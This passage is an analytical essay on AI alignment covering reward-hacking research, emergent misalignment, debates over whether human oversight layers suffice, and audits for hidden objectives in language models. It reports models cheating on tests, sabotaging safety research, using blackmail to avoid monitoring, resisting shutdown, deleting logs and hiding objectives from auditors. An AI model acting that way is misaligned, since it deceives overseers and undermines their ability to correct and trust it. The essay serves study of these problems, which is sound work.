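Capability can also help if developers use it to build a better reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b, so over-optimization did less harm. But a larger reward model is not always better. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs consisting of a sound answer and one written to exploit the scoring. They scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of cases on average. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

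### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models they had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims, though the tasks had never rewarded any of this. This is more worrying than the cheating itself, which developers could in principle prevent by fixing the tasks.

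*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a publicly available model. The model was given 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, along with hints about how to cheat, for example by making the program quit before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

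The researchers then looked for misconduct unrelated to programming. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another it could frame a colleague to increase its influence. The researchers combined these results and eight measures from automated conversations into a single score. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

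One surprisingly effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed about as low as in models that had never cheated. Anthropic had found the same. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model something general about how it behaves only when it goes against instructions. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, on other models, that found no measurable benefit.

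They also tried to give the model the same permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model's answers described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

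OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder kind of spread. A version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less deceptive. In a later Anthropic experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model called Hacker-Opus to cheat. The version they started from had never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack, which they take as a sign that reward hacking is a plausible cause of such attacks. They expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve.

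### Cheating in current models

Developers now report on reward hacking in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers reward hacking in its alignment assessment, alongside sabotage and the model's ability to recognize a test. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of tests in which the model could not complete the task honestly.

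| Impossible task | Instruction | Opus 4.6 cheated | Mythos Preview cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer screen | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer screen | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every comparison, but it cheated on a fifth of the programming tasks even after being explicitly told not to. A missing requirement explains this less well than it explains the customer-service case.

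An outside audit found a less orderly pattern. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge 3,810 successful attempts at standard agent tests. They counted an attempt as cheating only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to its score. On one programming benchmark, they compared models on tasks that every model in a group had passed. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had cheated on 24% of these tasks and the later Fable 5 on 73%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

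Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment. The models mostly cheated by looking up the solution in the project's history, and the researchers had not made sure that each model had the same access to that history or to the internet, so the newest models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat. Still, the figures show that a new generation does not always cheat more than the last.

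How developers train a model may affect how often it cheats more than its size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded cheating rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, notes that DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its reinforcement learning, cheated only 0.6% of the time. The review treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models and draws no conclusions about scale.

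### Whether language models have objectives

A sceptic can object that the CoinRun agent may have had no goal of moving right, only a habit of pressing the right-hand button. Langosco and colleagues' definition accounts for this possibility. They compare how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the system were following a fixed rule of response. In a small grid world, they moved the target, and an agent that went competently to the target's old position was judged goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. An agent that got stuck when they moved its starting point scored 0.07. They treat an objective as whatever goal best predicts the behaviour, and do not claim to have found a goal stored inside the network. They also concede that the calculation soon becomes impossible for complex systems.

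Language models fit the description only partly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities to achieve a given goal, and finds that most do not use them fully. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it cheated in another. A model with a single settled objective of maximizing its score should have been more consistent, so "a tendency to cheat under certain conditions" may describe many current models more accurately. The alignment researchers' concern still applies, because tests can also miss a conditional tendency. But a model that steadily pursues one hidden aim now looks less like the typical case.

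The term "objective" might also explain nothing. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a student says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that a model cheats because it has a cheating objective would be no better, unless the claim predicted something new. Claims about objectives sometimes do. "Move right" and "go to the wall" predicted different behaviour at a permeable wall, and only "move right" matched the result. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a similar success with language models. Researchers questioned models during training to see whether they had picked up the ingredients of cheating. The answers predicted how much a model would cheat later, about 40 training steps ahead, even when it still rarely cheated. So something in those models could be detected before they acted on it, whether or not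 "objective" is the best name for it.

The most serious doubt may be whether the results hold outside the experiments. CoinRun's agents were tiny, and the over-optimization curve was measured using a machine in place of human judges. Jose and Stastny told their model how to cheat and gave it problems it could not solve honestly. Their misconduct scenarios were staged, and another AI model decided what counted as misconduct. A company cannot use these results to estimate how often its own product will misbehave.

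OpenAI's ordinary training had accidentally rewarded cheating before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to dismiss reward hacking as something that happens only in laboratory experiments. There is much less evidence of goal misgeneralization outside small games, partly because demonstrating it requires knowing what the model was supposed to learn and which coincidence in the training data caused it to learn something else.

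## The alignment researchers' objection, premise by premise

The objection to Shneiderman's three layers draws on several writers, most of whom had other targets in mind. As a single argument it has four premises:

1. Each layer reduces risk by finding a failure and correcting it.
2. A capable system with a subtly wrong objective can pass every check.
3. The first failure that anyone sees may come too late to correct.
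4. No layer supplies a way to give a system the right objective, or to verify that it has one.

The conclusion is that the layers alone do not make such a system safe. The premises are about what can or may happen, so they don't show that a disaster is likely. If they are true, though, a company could follow all fifteen of Shneiderman's recommendations and still have no good reason to trust such a system.

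### Where the argument comes from

Most of the reasoning about failure and correction comes from John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, he writes, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If that works for AI, he expects humanity to survive, so he wants alignment researchers to focus on the cases where it fails. He never mentions human-centred AI, but his argument is relevant to it because Shneiderman's cycle of recording, investigating and redesigning is a form of iterative design.

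In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human choices, described a society guided by whatever it can measure. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt. Neither work discusses human-centred AI.

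Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes closest. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he responds to the suggestion that AI is no threat because people and machines will work in teams. He cites a letter to Congress in which David Kenny, then a vice president at IBM, wrote that valuable AI systems augment human intelligence and do not replace workers. Russell calls such teams a desirable goal, but says a team fails if its members' objectives conflict. Talk of teams therefore draws attention to the alignment problem, but "highlighting the problem is not the same as solving it". He says more bluntly in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that misaligned values rule out teamwork, so the suggestion assumes what it has to prove.

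Shneiderman doesn't want AI teammates either, so part of this objection doesn't apply to his view. But a supertool that works towards something its user doesn't want has much the same defect as a disloyal teammate.

Shneiderman has shown little patience with distant dangers. In November 2023 he welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI because it shifted discussion from "long-term worries and vague threats" to fixing problems and preventing harm. He complained that the Bletchley Declaration, from a 28-country AI safety summit that month, did not specify who would do what by when. The objection to his layers doesn't specify tasks either. That is a good reason to prefer his proposals as a plan of work, but it doesn't show whether the objection's premises are true.

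### Acting before anything fails

The claim that every layer works by finding failures is false as it stands. Teams write requirements and analyse hazards before there is a system to fail, and Shneiderman's scheme includes review of plans. Russell himself gives an example from biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes between organisms, and some feared that this could endanger human health and the environment. Although no epidemic had occurred, meetings at Asilomar in California in 1973 and 1975 led first to a moratorium on such experiments and then to guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk.

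Alignment researchers answer that people can plan only for dangers they can describe. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Peter Norvig consider a machine whose only objective is to win a game. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or take over other computers to gain processing power. They conclude that nobody can anticipate all the ways a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave.

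A hazard analyst has a partial answer, because she doesn't need to list every trick. A machine with no network connection can't take over other computers, whatever might lead it to try. As with STAMP, this protection weakens as a company gives an agent more connections.

Wentworth describes a case in which the danger is easy to state but nobody asks about it. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works and spreads around the world before people discover that they can easily turn the generator into a bomb. They could have learned this earlier by asking the model. This case arguably favours Shneiderman, since a review board exists to ask that sort of question.

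His story of a medieval lord is harder to answer. The lord's enemy has a technologist who runs water through a heap of dung and mixes the liquid with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge between them, and he could test the claim only by following a recipe for explosives he doesn't understand. Reviewers of a system that knows far more than they do might be in the same position.

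Wentworth also uses leaded gasoline as a historical example. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests did not reveal what it would do to people over decades of widespread use. But the history supports him less than he suggests. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and American regulators did not begin to phase the fuel out until the 1970s.

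So people foresaw the harm, and stronger oversight might have prevented it. But Henderson could not show how much harm the fuel would do, and a regulator who banned it in 1926 would have given up an obvious benefit to avoid an uncertain danger.

A wrong objective puts reviewers in a similar position. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Russell quotes, warned that anyone who builds a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The general hazard is therefore well known, and a review board can restrict a system because of it, but the board can't learn from a general warning whether a particular system has the fault. The premise holds in a weaker form, which is that the layers reduce risk by acting on dangers someone can recognize.

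### Passing every check

Wentworth's main analogy is a software executive who rewards developers for reducing error messages on his dashboard. They can do this by fixing errors or by writing software that fails silently. The dashboard improves either way, but unseen problems accumulate and customers get worse software over time.

Wentworth thinks that training a model on human approval has the same effect. Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes, and human raters would notice 900 of them. Training eliminates 95% of the mistakes that raters notice and none of the others. The model now makes only 145 mistakes, but raters notice just 45 of them. The share they notice has fallen from 90% to 31%, so they learn much less from checking the model.

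So far nothing has become worse, because the 100 unnoticed mistakes were there from the start. Wentworth makes the stronger claim that training will add to them, since an answer that conceals a problem can earn more approval than one that reveals it. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have been an example. Wentworth calls the method "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes, which is probably too harsh for tasks where developers can check the work another way, such as by running the code. But models have learned to cheat on those checks too.

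In a passage that Wentworth quotes, Christiano imagines the same process in whole institutions. Police who want to reduce complaints can suppress them, and companies that want higher profits can manipulate customers and capture their regulators. People notice and fix these flawed measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to follow. Christiano offers no data for this forecast. Shneiderman's third layer depends on regulators and law enforcement, which are among the institutions that go wrong in it.

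Yet visibility is a matter of degree, and a wrong objective will often show itself in small ways before it does serious damage. If a fault appears in a share q of an assistant's conversations, and reviewers recognize it in a share r of those, a review of n conversations should turn up about

n × q × r

recognized cases. With a fault in one conversation in 1,000, reviewers who recognize it one time in 20, and 100,000 conversations, that comes to five. If the cases are independent, the chance of recognizing none is less than 1%. Mediocre reviewers can therefore catch a subtle fault if they read enough.

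The calculation is not reassuring if r is zero. That can happen if all the reviewers have the same blind spot, or if the system behaves well whenever it can detect that someone is checking.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher who is less certain than Wentworth, explores the middle ground in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines an AI roughly as capable as a thousand very clever people working together. Its developers have trained it to accept correction, but their examples contained mistakes, so it has learned a slightly wrong version of what they wanted. They can read its reasoning and have surrounded it with monitors and traps. Harms agrees with Wentworth that trying to perfect such a system step by step would probably fail, but he disputes that anyone can know this in advance.

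Harms compares the developers to an algebra teacher to show how behaviour can be evidence of something hidden. A student who solves equations may be cheating or may have memorized a few tricks. The teacher can look for cheating devices, set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. No single test proves that the student understands algebra, but each one she passes makes it more likely. Harms adds that an observer who sees a beaver build a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water learns something about the beaver's goal.

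A critic in the comments replies that training can reward a model for sounding as if it had searched its own mind for problems, but cannot directly reward the search itself. The critic adds that people who infer something hidden from something easy to observe usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would often do better to ignore what they observe.

That seems too sweeping, because an indirect measure becomes useful once somebody has checked it against what it is meant to measure in enough cases, as researchers have done with pulse oximeters. The critic's point is stronger for a model's objectives, because researchers know of few confirmed cases to check against, apart from models in which they have deliberately planted an objective.

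Developers also have to treat small problems as symptoms of deeper ones. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail is that a company notices a problem and trains the model until it no longer notices the problem. Suppose an agent deletes its logs in one test out of 200. The company penalizes the deletion, and the rate in its tests falls to zero. The agent may have lost whatever tendency led to the deletions, or it may have learned when deletion brings a penalty. The company can't find out which by repeating the tests it used in training.

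The premise holds best for general-purpose systems whose work people cannot judge by an independent measure, and for systems that can recognize a test. It is much weaker for a loan model whose predictions the bank can later compare with repayments. Nobody has shown that a current model has passed every available check while pursuing a wrong objective. That would be hard to show, because anyone who discovered the objective would have found a check that worked.

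### When the first visible failure comes too late

Yudkowsky gives the starkest version of this premise, arguing that people must get alignment right the first time an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to try again after a failure. He doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle, but he thinks the lack of a second chance makes it far harder than ordinary engineering. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair.

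The Mars Polar Lander shows that a skilled team can fail at such an attempt. But NASA could try again, and a related lander reached the surface safely in 2008. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if a failed first attempt also destroys the means of recovery.

Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine would try to prevent people from switching it off, whatever its objective, because it couldn't achieve the objective while off. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that people can reset a less capable machine and correct its objective, but that a wrong objective in a more capable one would set up a kind of chess match that humanity would lose. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who take this view generally think that activating a superintelligent AI before solving alignment would be irreversible.

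The failure could also be slow. In Christiano's account, people gradually lose their influence over institutions that pursue measurable goals, and they may never agree that something has gone wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give perhaps the fullest reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades and with people still in charge. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. Methods may advance quickly, but organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also rearranged the building and the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace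 where safety is critical, which would give society time to notice failures and respond.

They also distinguish a system's capabilities from its power. A brilliant system with no access to money, machinery or networks can't do much by itself, so they would focus on controlling that access. Their methods come largely from safety engineering and computer security, and include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving a system only the permissions its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to be directing and supervising AI.

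In a well-known thought experiment about wrong objectives, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a system so much power before it had proved itself in less important work, and that a system which took instructions so literally would fail there. They take deception more seriously, where a system seems aligned until it has the power to do harm, but they treat it as an important engineering problem rather than a reason to expect catastrophe. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to look for deception, and put defences outside the model so that safety doesn't depend on its being aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies for resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering from them, and they want governments to collect better evidence,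 including incident reports.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds a similar view. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the arguments of well-known optimists and pessimists, attributes to him the belief that superintelligence will arrive through a series of incrementally smarter systems. Developers could then manage the risks as they went along.

This reply to the objection fits Shneiderman's theory best. It gives managers, auditors and regulators a definite task at each step, and it doesn't require anyone to read an objective out of a neural network.

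Alignment researchers can answer that each step provides evidence only about the steps below it. Suppose an employer lets a new bookkeeper handle £100, then £1,000, then £1 million. If the bookkeeper would never risk his job for £1,000 but would for £1 million, the employer can't learn this from his record with the smaller sums. Likewise, an AI's objective might not affect its behaviour until the AI has a certain amount of power. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about literal-minded systems doesn't cover this case, since a system that understands its instructions perfectly would do well in the early steps. Their defences against deception do cover it, but the two sides disagree about how well those defences would work.

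Behaviour can also change suddenly when capability rises gradually, as it did in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, where the larger agents stopped on the slip road. Harms thinks watchful developers could notice a moderate jump in capability and halt the system, but he accepts that a large enough jump would defeat every precaution.

The argument from slow adoption is also incomplete, because it describes hospitals and banks better than AI companies' own laboratories, where new models get tools and computing power before anyone else has used them. Giving models power in stages works only if the first stage is secure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, a stage that was supposed to come before models were given real power.

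Some alignment researchers also want to develop AI in stages. Russell says that if he knew superintelligent AI was a decade away, he would try to persuade developers to postpone general-purpose agents and build an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions and has no direct access to the internet. He thinks it would be easier to control and still worth trillions of dollars. But he warns that a system whose objective is to answer accurately and quickly has an incentive to acquire more computing power and to make its users ask simpler questions, and that nobody has built a firewall that keeps out even ordinary humans. The leading developers have since started selling agents that act on the internet.

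People can also prepare to survive a failure that they haven't prevented. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that such preparations are much more practical than slowing AI development or waiting for a solution to alignment. It includes preparations for harm that the emergency response itself might cause, such as plans for supplying a whole country with food and water. These plans also matter for the off-switch, because a government that can't keep people fed without its computer systems may not dare to shut them down, even if it has the means.

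The premise does not fit the incidents of 2026, which did damage that the victims could repair. It is most plausible for much more capable future systems with access to essential services or to actions that can't be reversed. Restricting that access makes the premise less likely to hold, and the layers can help enforce the restrictions. But companies may not accept these restrictions for long, because agents with fewer restrictions are so valuable.

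### Who holds the objective

Shneiderman could reject the demand behind the last premise. On his view, an AI system is a far more powerful tool than a hammer, but its user still decides what to do with it. A hammer has no objective of its own, and if the same is true of an AI system, the layers don't need to supply or verify one.

This works for a hammer, but less well for a navigation app. The driver chooses the destination and remains responsible for the car, but the app sets the route, and if it always minimises journey length it may send a stream of traffic past a school. Its behaviour is directed at something the driver didn't choose and may not know about, which is all "objective" has to mean in the argument.

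Russell makes two further points about tools. The first is that research on narrow tools can lead to general methods. For example, LeCun's work on a system that read handwriting on cheques produced the neural networks that later largely solved object recognition. The second is that many useful tools have to be agents, meaning that they perceive a situation and act on it, as a robot must to clean a house and look after the dog. These points suggest that tools and agents can't be kept separate, and by late 2026 companies were selling general-purpose agents as tools for office work. They don't show that any particular tool is dangerous, since a robot vacuum cleaner is also an agent in this sense and does no great harm.

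In a related reply, which Russell discusses, LeCun argues that machines have no instinct for self-preservation and no jealousy, and that nobody has a reason to build such drives into them. Russell answers that even without the instinct, a robot that has to fetch coffee will avoid destruction, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed. This logic is sound for a machine that plans well and pursues its goal consistently, but many current language models often don't.

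Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who repeated the face-recognition audit in 2018, and Roel Dobbe raise a different challenge in their 2020 workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. The paper responds to an influential research agenda on AI accidents, which covered problems such as reward hacking and harmful side effects. Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents and found that the agenda's terms described some of what had gone wrong. But those terms define a failure as a departure from what the designers intended, and Raji and Dobbe argue that a fuller explanation has to include the people and institutions around the system.

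The health-care algorithm predicted costs, as its developer wanted, so in a narrow sense it was aligned despite its bias. Patients, doctors and regulators needed a say in what it should aim for. Which objective to choose is partly a political question, and Shneiderman's outside overseers are better placed to raise it than a team of alignment researchers.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) agrees with more of this than his critics might expect. He writes that people's objectives are "in us, and not in the machines". In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he also said that nobody he knows in alignment believes there is a single universal set of human values to put into a machine. The disagreement is over what happens after people choose an objective. However fairly they choose it, a machine that acts for them still has to behave accordingly, and somebody has to find out whether it does.

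Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns it from what they do. The simplest illustration is the "off-switch game", a mathematical model that Rohin Shah explains in his review of *Human Compatible* for the *Alignment Newsletter*. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know u, the action's value to a person. It can act, which gives u, switch itself off, which gives 0, or wait and let the person decide. A perfectly rational person would allow the action only if u is positive, so waiting gives the larger of u and 0. On average, waiting is therefore at least as good for the robot as either of the other options.

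Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that u is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and waiting is worth 6, because the person would prevent the bad outcome. If the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, waiting is still worth 5 on average.

If the robot is instead 95% sure that u is +10, waiting for the same fallible person is worth 8.5 and acting at once is worth 9, so the robot acts without asking. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but if its beliefs about the person are wrong, it ignores the off-switch just when the person needs it. Shah accepts this criticism, which other alignment researchers have made, but thinks reasonable starting beliefs might avoid the problem. He finds it plausible that people could correct a robot's mistakes about their preferences as they come up, because an uncertain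 robot lets them, though he isn't sure this would be enough.

People's preferences change, which also complicates the view that people should hold the objectives. Russell warns that a machine might subtly influence those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. According to Shah's summary of his book, Russell argues that social media algorithms already do this by making users more predictable and more extreme. Researchers disagree about how large that effect is. But if a system can change what its overseers want, their satisfaction is poor evidence that it is doing what they originally wanted.

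The premise describes the layers correctly. They can settle who chooses an objective and require somebody to check it, but they include no method for putting the objective into a neural network or reading it back out. Alignment researchers don't have a reliable method either. Developers did not build today's leading language models on Russell's principles, and Shah notes that systems created by learning alone may have problems that the principles don't address. Since nobody has a reliable method, it would be unfair to count its absence only against Shneiderman.

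### How much the argument proves

The layers would be useless only if nearly every dangerous system could pass every check and do irreparable harm before anyone noticed. The incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt this, since the agents left plenty of evidence and their victims recovered. Yudkowsky comes closest to concluding that the layers are useless, at least for the most capable systems. But he also wants governments to enforce an international ban on building those systems, which is a much more drastic form of independent oversight than Shneiderman has in mind.

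The argument supports the weaker conclusion that the layers are insufficient for general-purpose agents that have broad access and do work people can't easily judge. It has little force for narrow systems whose results people can measure independently.

Russell gives a reason to think the layers are also necessary. Even if researchers found a safe design, somebody would still have to make sure developers used it. He wants the research community to agree on design templates first, so that policymakers know what to require. He is less hopeful about enforcement, because a malicious or careless developer could remove the safeguards and the world has never managed to suppress malware.

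In what he calls thinking out loud, Harms roughly estimates a 25% chance that a jump in capability would ruin the attempt to perfect his imagined AI, a 50% chance that deception would, and a 70% chance that confusion about what "accepting correction" means would. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If they tend to occur together, the chance is higher, though on his figures it can't exceed 30%.

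These odds are too low to justify risking humanity, and Harms considers it reckless to try to build a superintelligence at all. But in estimating 11%, he already assumes excellent computer security, constant monitoring and staff who are eager to find flaws. These safeguards closely resemble Shneiderman's first two layers, and without them the estimate would be lower.

Wentworth's conclusion is mainly about how researchers should spend their time. He reasons that where trial and error works for alignment, people will probably survive anyway, so extra effort is worth more where it fails. His reasoning depends on companies carrying out the trial and error properly, and OpenAI's failure to act on its early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face suggests that they may not.

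## Testing for hidden objectives and arguing that a system is safe

Nobody can say how often auditors miss a wrong objective in an ordinary AI model, because nobody knows which models have one. Researchers can instead train a model to pursue an objective they have chosen, then ask auditors who don't know about the objective to investigate the model. If auditors can find such an objective, independent oversight might be able to catch faults before they do any harm.

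### A model that learned to please its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe the most direct experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They chose an objective that ordinary training might also produce, which was to give whatever answers a reward model would score highly. A reward model stands in for human raters during training.

The researchers first trained a language model on many invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, for instance, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate. Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, so that it put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited the other five, though it had only read about them. That would be surprising if it had only learned 47 separate habits, and it supports describing the behaviour as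 directed at high scores. Finally, the researchers trained the model not to disclose this objective when asked.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send messages and read the answers, much like a customer, and did not find it.

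The successful teams combined several methods. They looked for odd behaviour in conversation and searched the training data for text that might explain it. An auditor who notices chocolate in a soup recipe, for example, can search for the word and find an invented article about reward models. Teams also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break the numbers inside a network into thousands of patterns, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. If a pattern that responds to text about flawed reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, the auditor has a good clue to the hidden objective.

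### What auditors need to see

Four teams are a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The data probably mattered a great deal, since some of the documents practically described the objective.

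A real company's training data is unlikely to contain such a description. But a company also has records of its training tasks and scoring rules, which can be nearly as informative. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside auditor with the company's records could have looked for the impossible training tasks that helped teach them to cheat. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information. Real auditors therefore usually work in conditions closer to the fourth team's.

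The experiment therefore supports giving auditors more access, including a way to search the model's training data. It offers less support for the idea that access to the weights alone would be enough.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play this game only once with a given model, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Under realistic conditions, an agent succeeded in 13% of its attempts to find the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

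If an auditor makes four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time. But whoever reads the results has to pick out the correct answer from several wrong ones without already knowing it, so repeated attempts help less than the 43% figure suggests.

Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that designs tests for behaviours a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, these tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that did not, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Finding a fault seems to be much harder when nobody has described it beforehand.

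One planted objective can't show how auditing tools perform in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 models with hidden behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

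The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The table gives its average success rate with ordinary chat alone and with various tools added.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
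| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. In text completion, it continues raw text with no user or assistant. In the second method, it writes the next message from an imagined user. Its training not to confess mostly concerned what it says as an assistant, so it may reveal more in these other roles. For instance, the model that favoured Anthropic's staff invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare how it treated people from different companies.

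These three tools were little use without a helper model that generated many varied prompts. On its own, the auditor never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it could have.

Steering, which shifts the numbers inside the network towards values typical of honest answers, did worse than ordinary chat. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time following these false leads. This is a reason for caution about treating a model's confession as evidence.

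The auditor could also fail to understand good evidence. One model, given impossible programming problems, wrote answers only to pass the tests and presented them as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder highlighted patterns associated with competitive programming, a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In *AuditBench*, the best tools needed only text and no access to the weights, which complicates the lesson from Marks and colleagues' experiment. A public chat service normally adds the user and assistant labels itself, so ordinary customers can't use some of these methods. An auditor therefore needs the developer to provide less restricted access to the model. In another experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors using text alone could not identify models trained to underperform on purpose.

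### How much a clean audit proves

Success rates in *AuditBench* varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The rate was only 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, and no tool improved on the result for ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of model best represents the difficulty of auditing future systems.

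Suppose that before an audit, someone puts the probability that a model has a hidden objective at p, and that an audit would find it with probability s. If the audit never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If the probability p that a model has a hidden objective starts at 20%, a clean audit by the best method (detection rate s = 58%) lowers it to about 9.5%. For the hardest models (s = 22%), it falls only to about 16%. The first result is a real improvement, but either probability would be alarming if the model had access to a power grid.

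These rates may also overstate the auditor's ability, because it knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. But a stronger model would probably do better than Haiku, and human specialists with full access did very well in 2025.

The main doubt is whether an objective that arises by itself would be as easy to find as one that researchers plant. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect it would be harder. They added each behaviour in a brief extra round of training, which tends to change a small, recognizable part of a network's internal computation. An objective that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely through the network, and no single batch of data would explain it.

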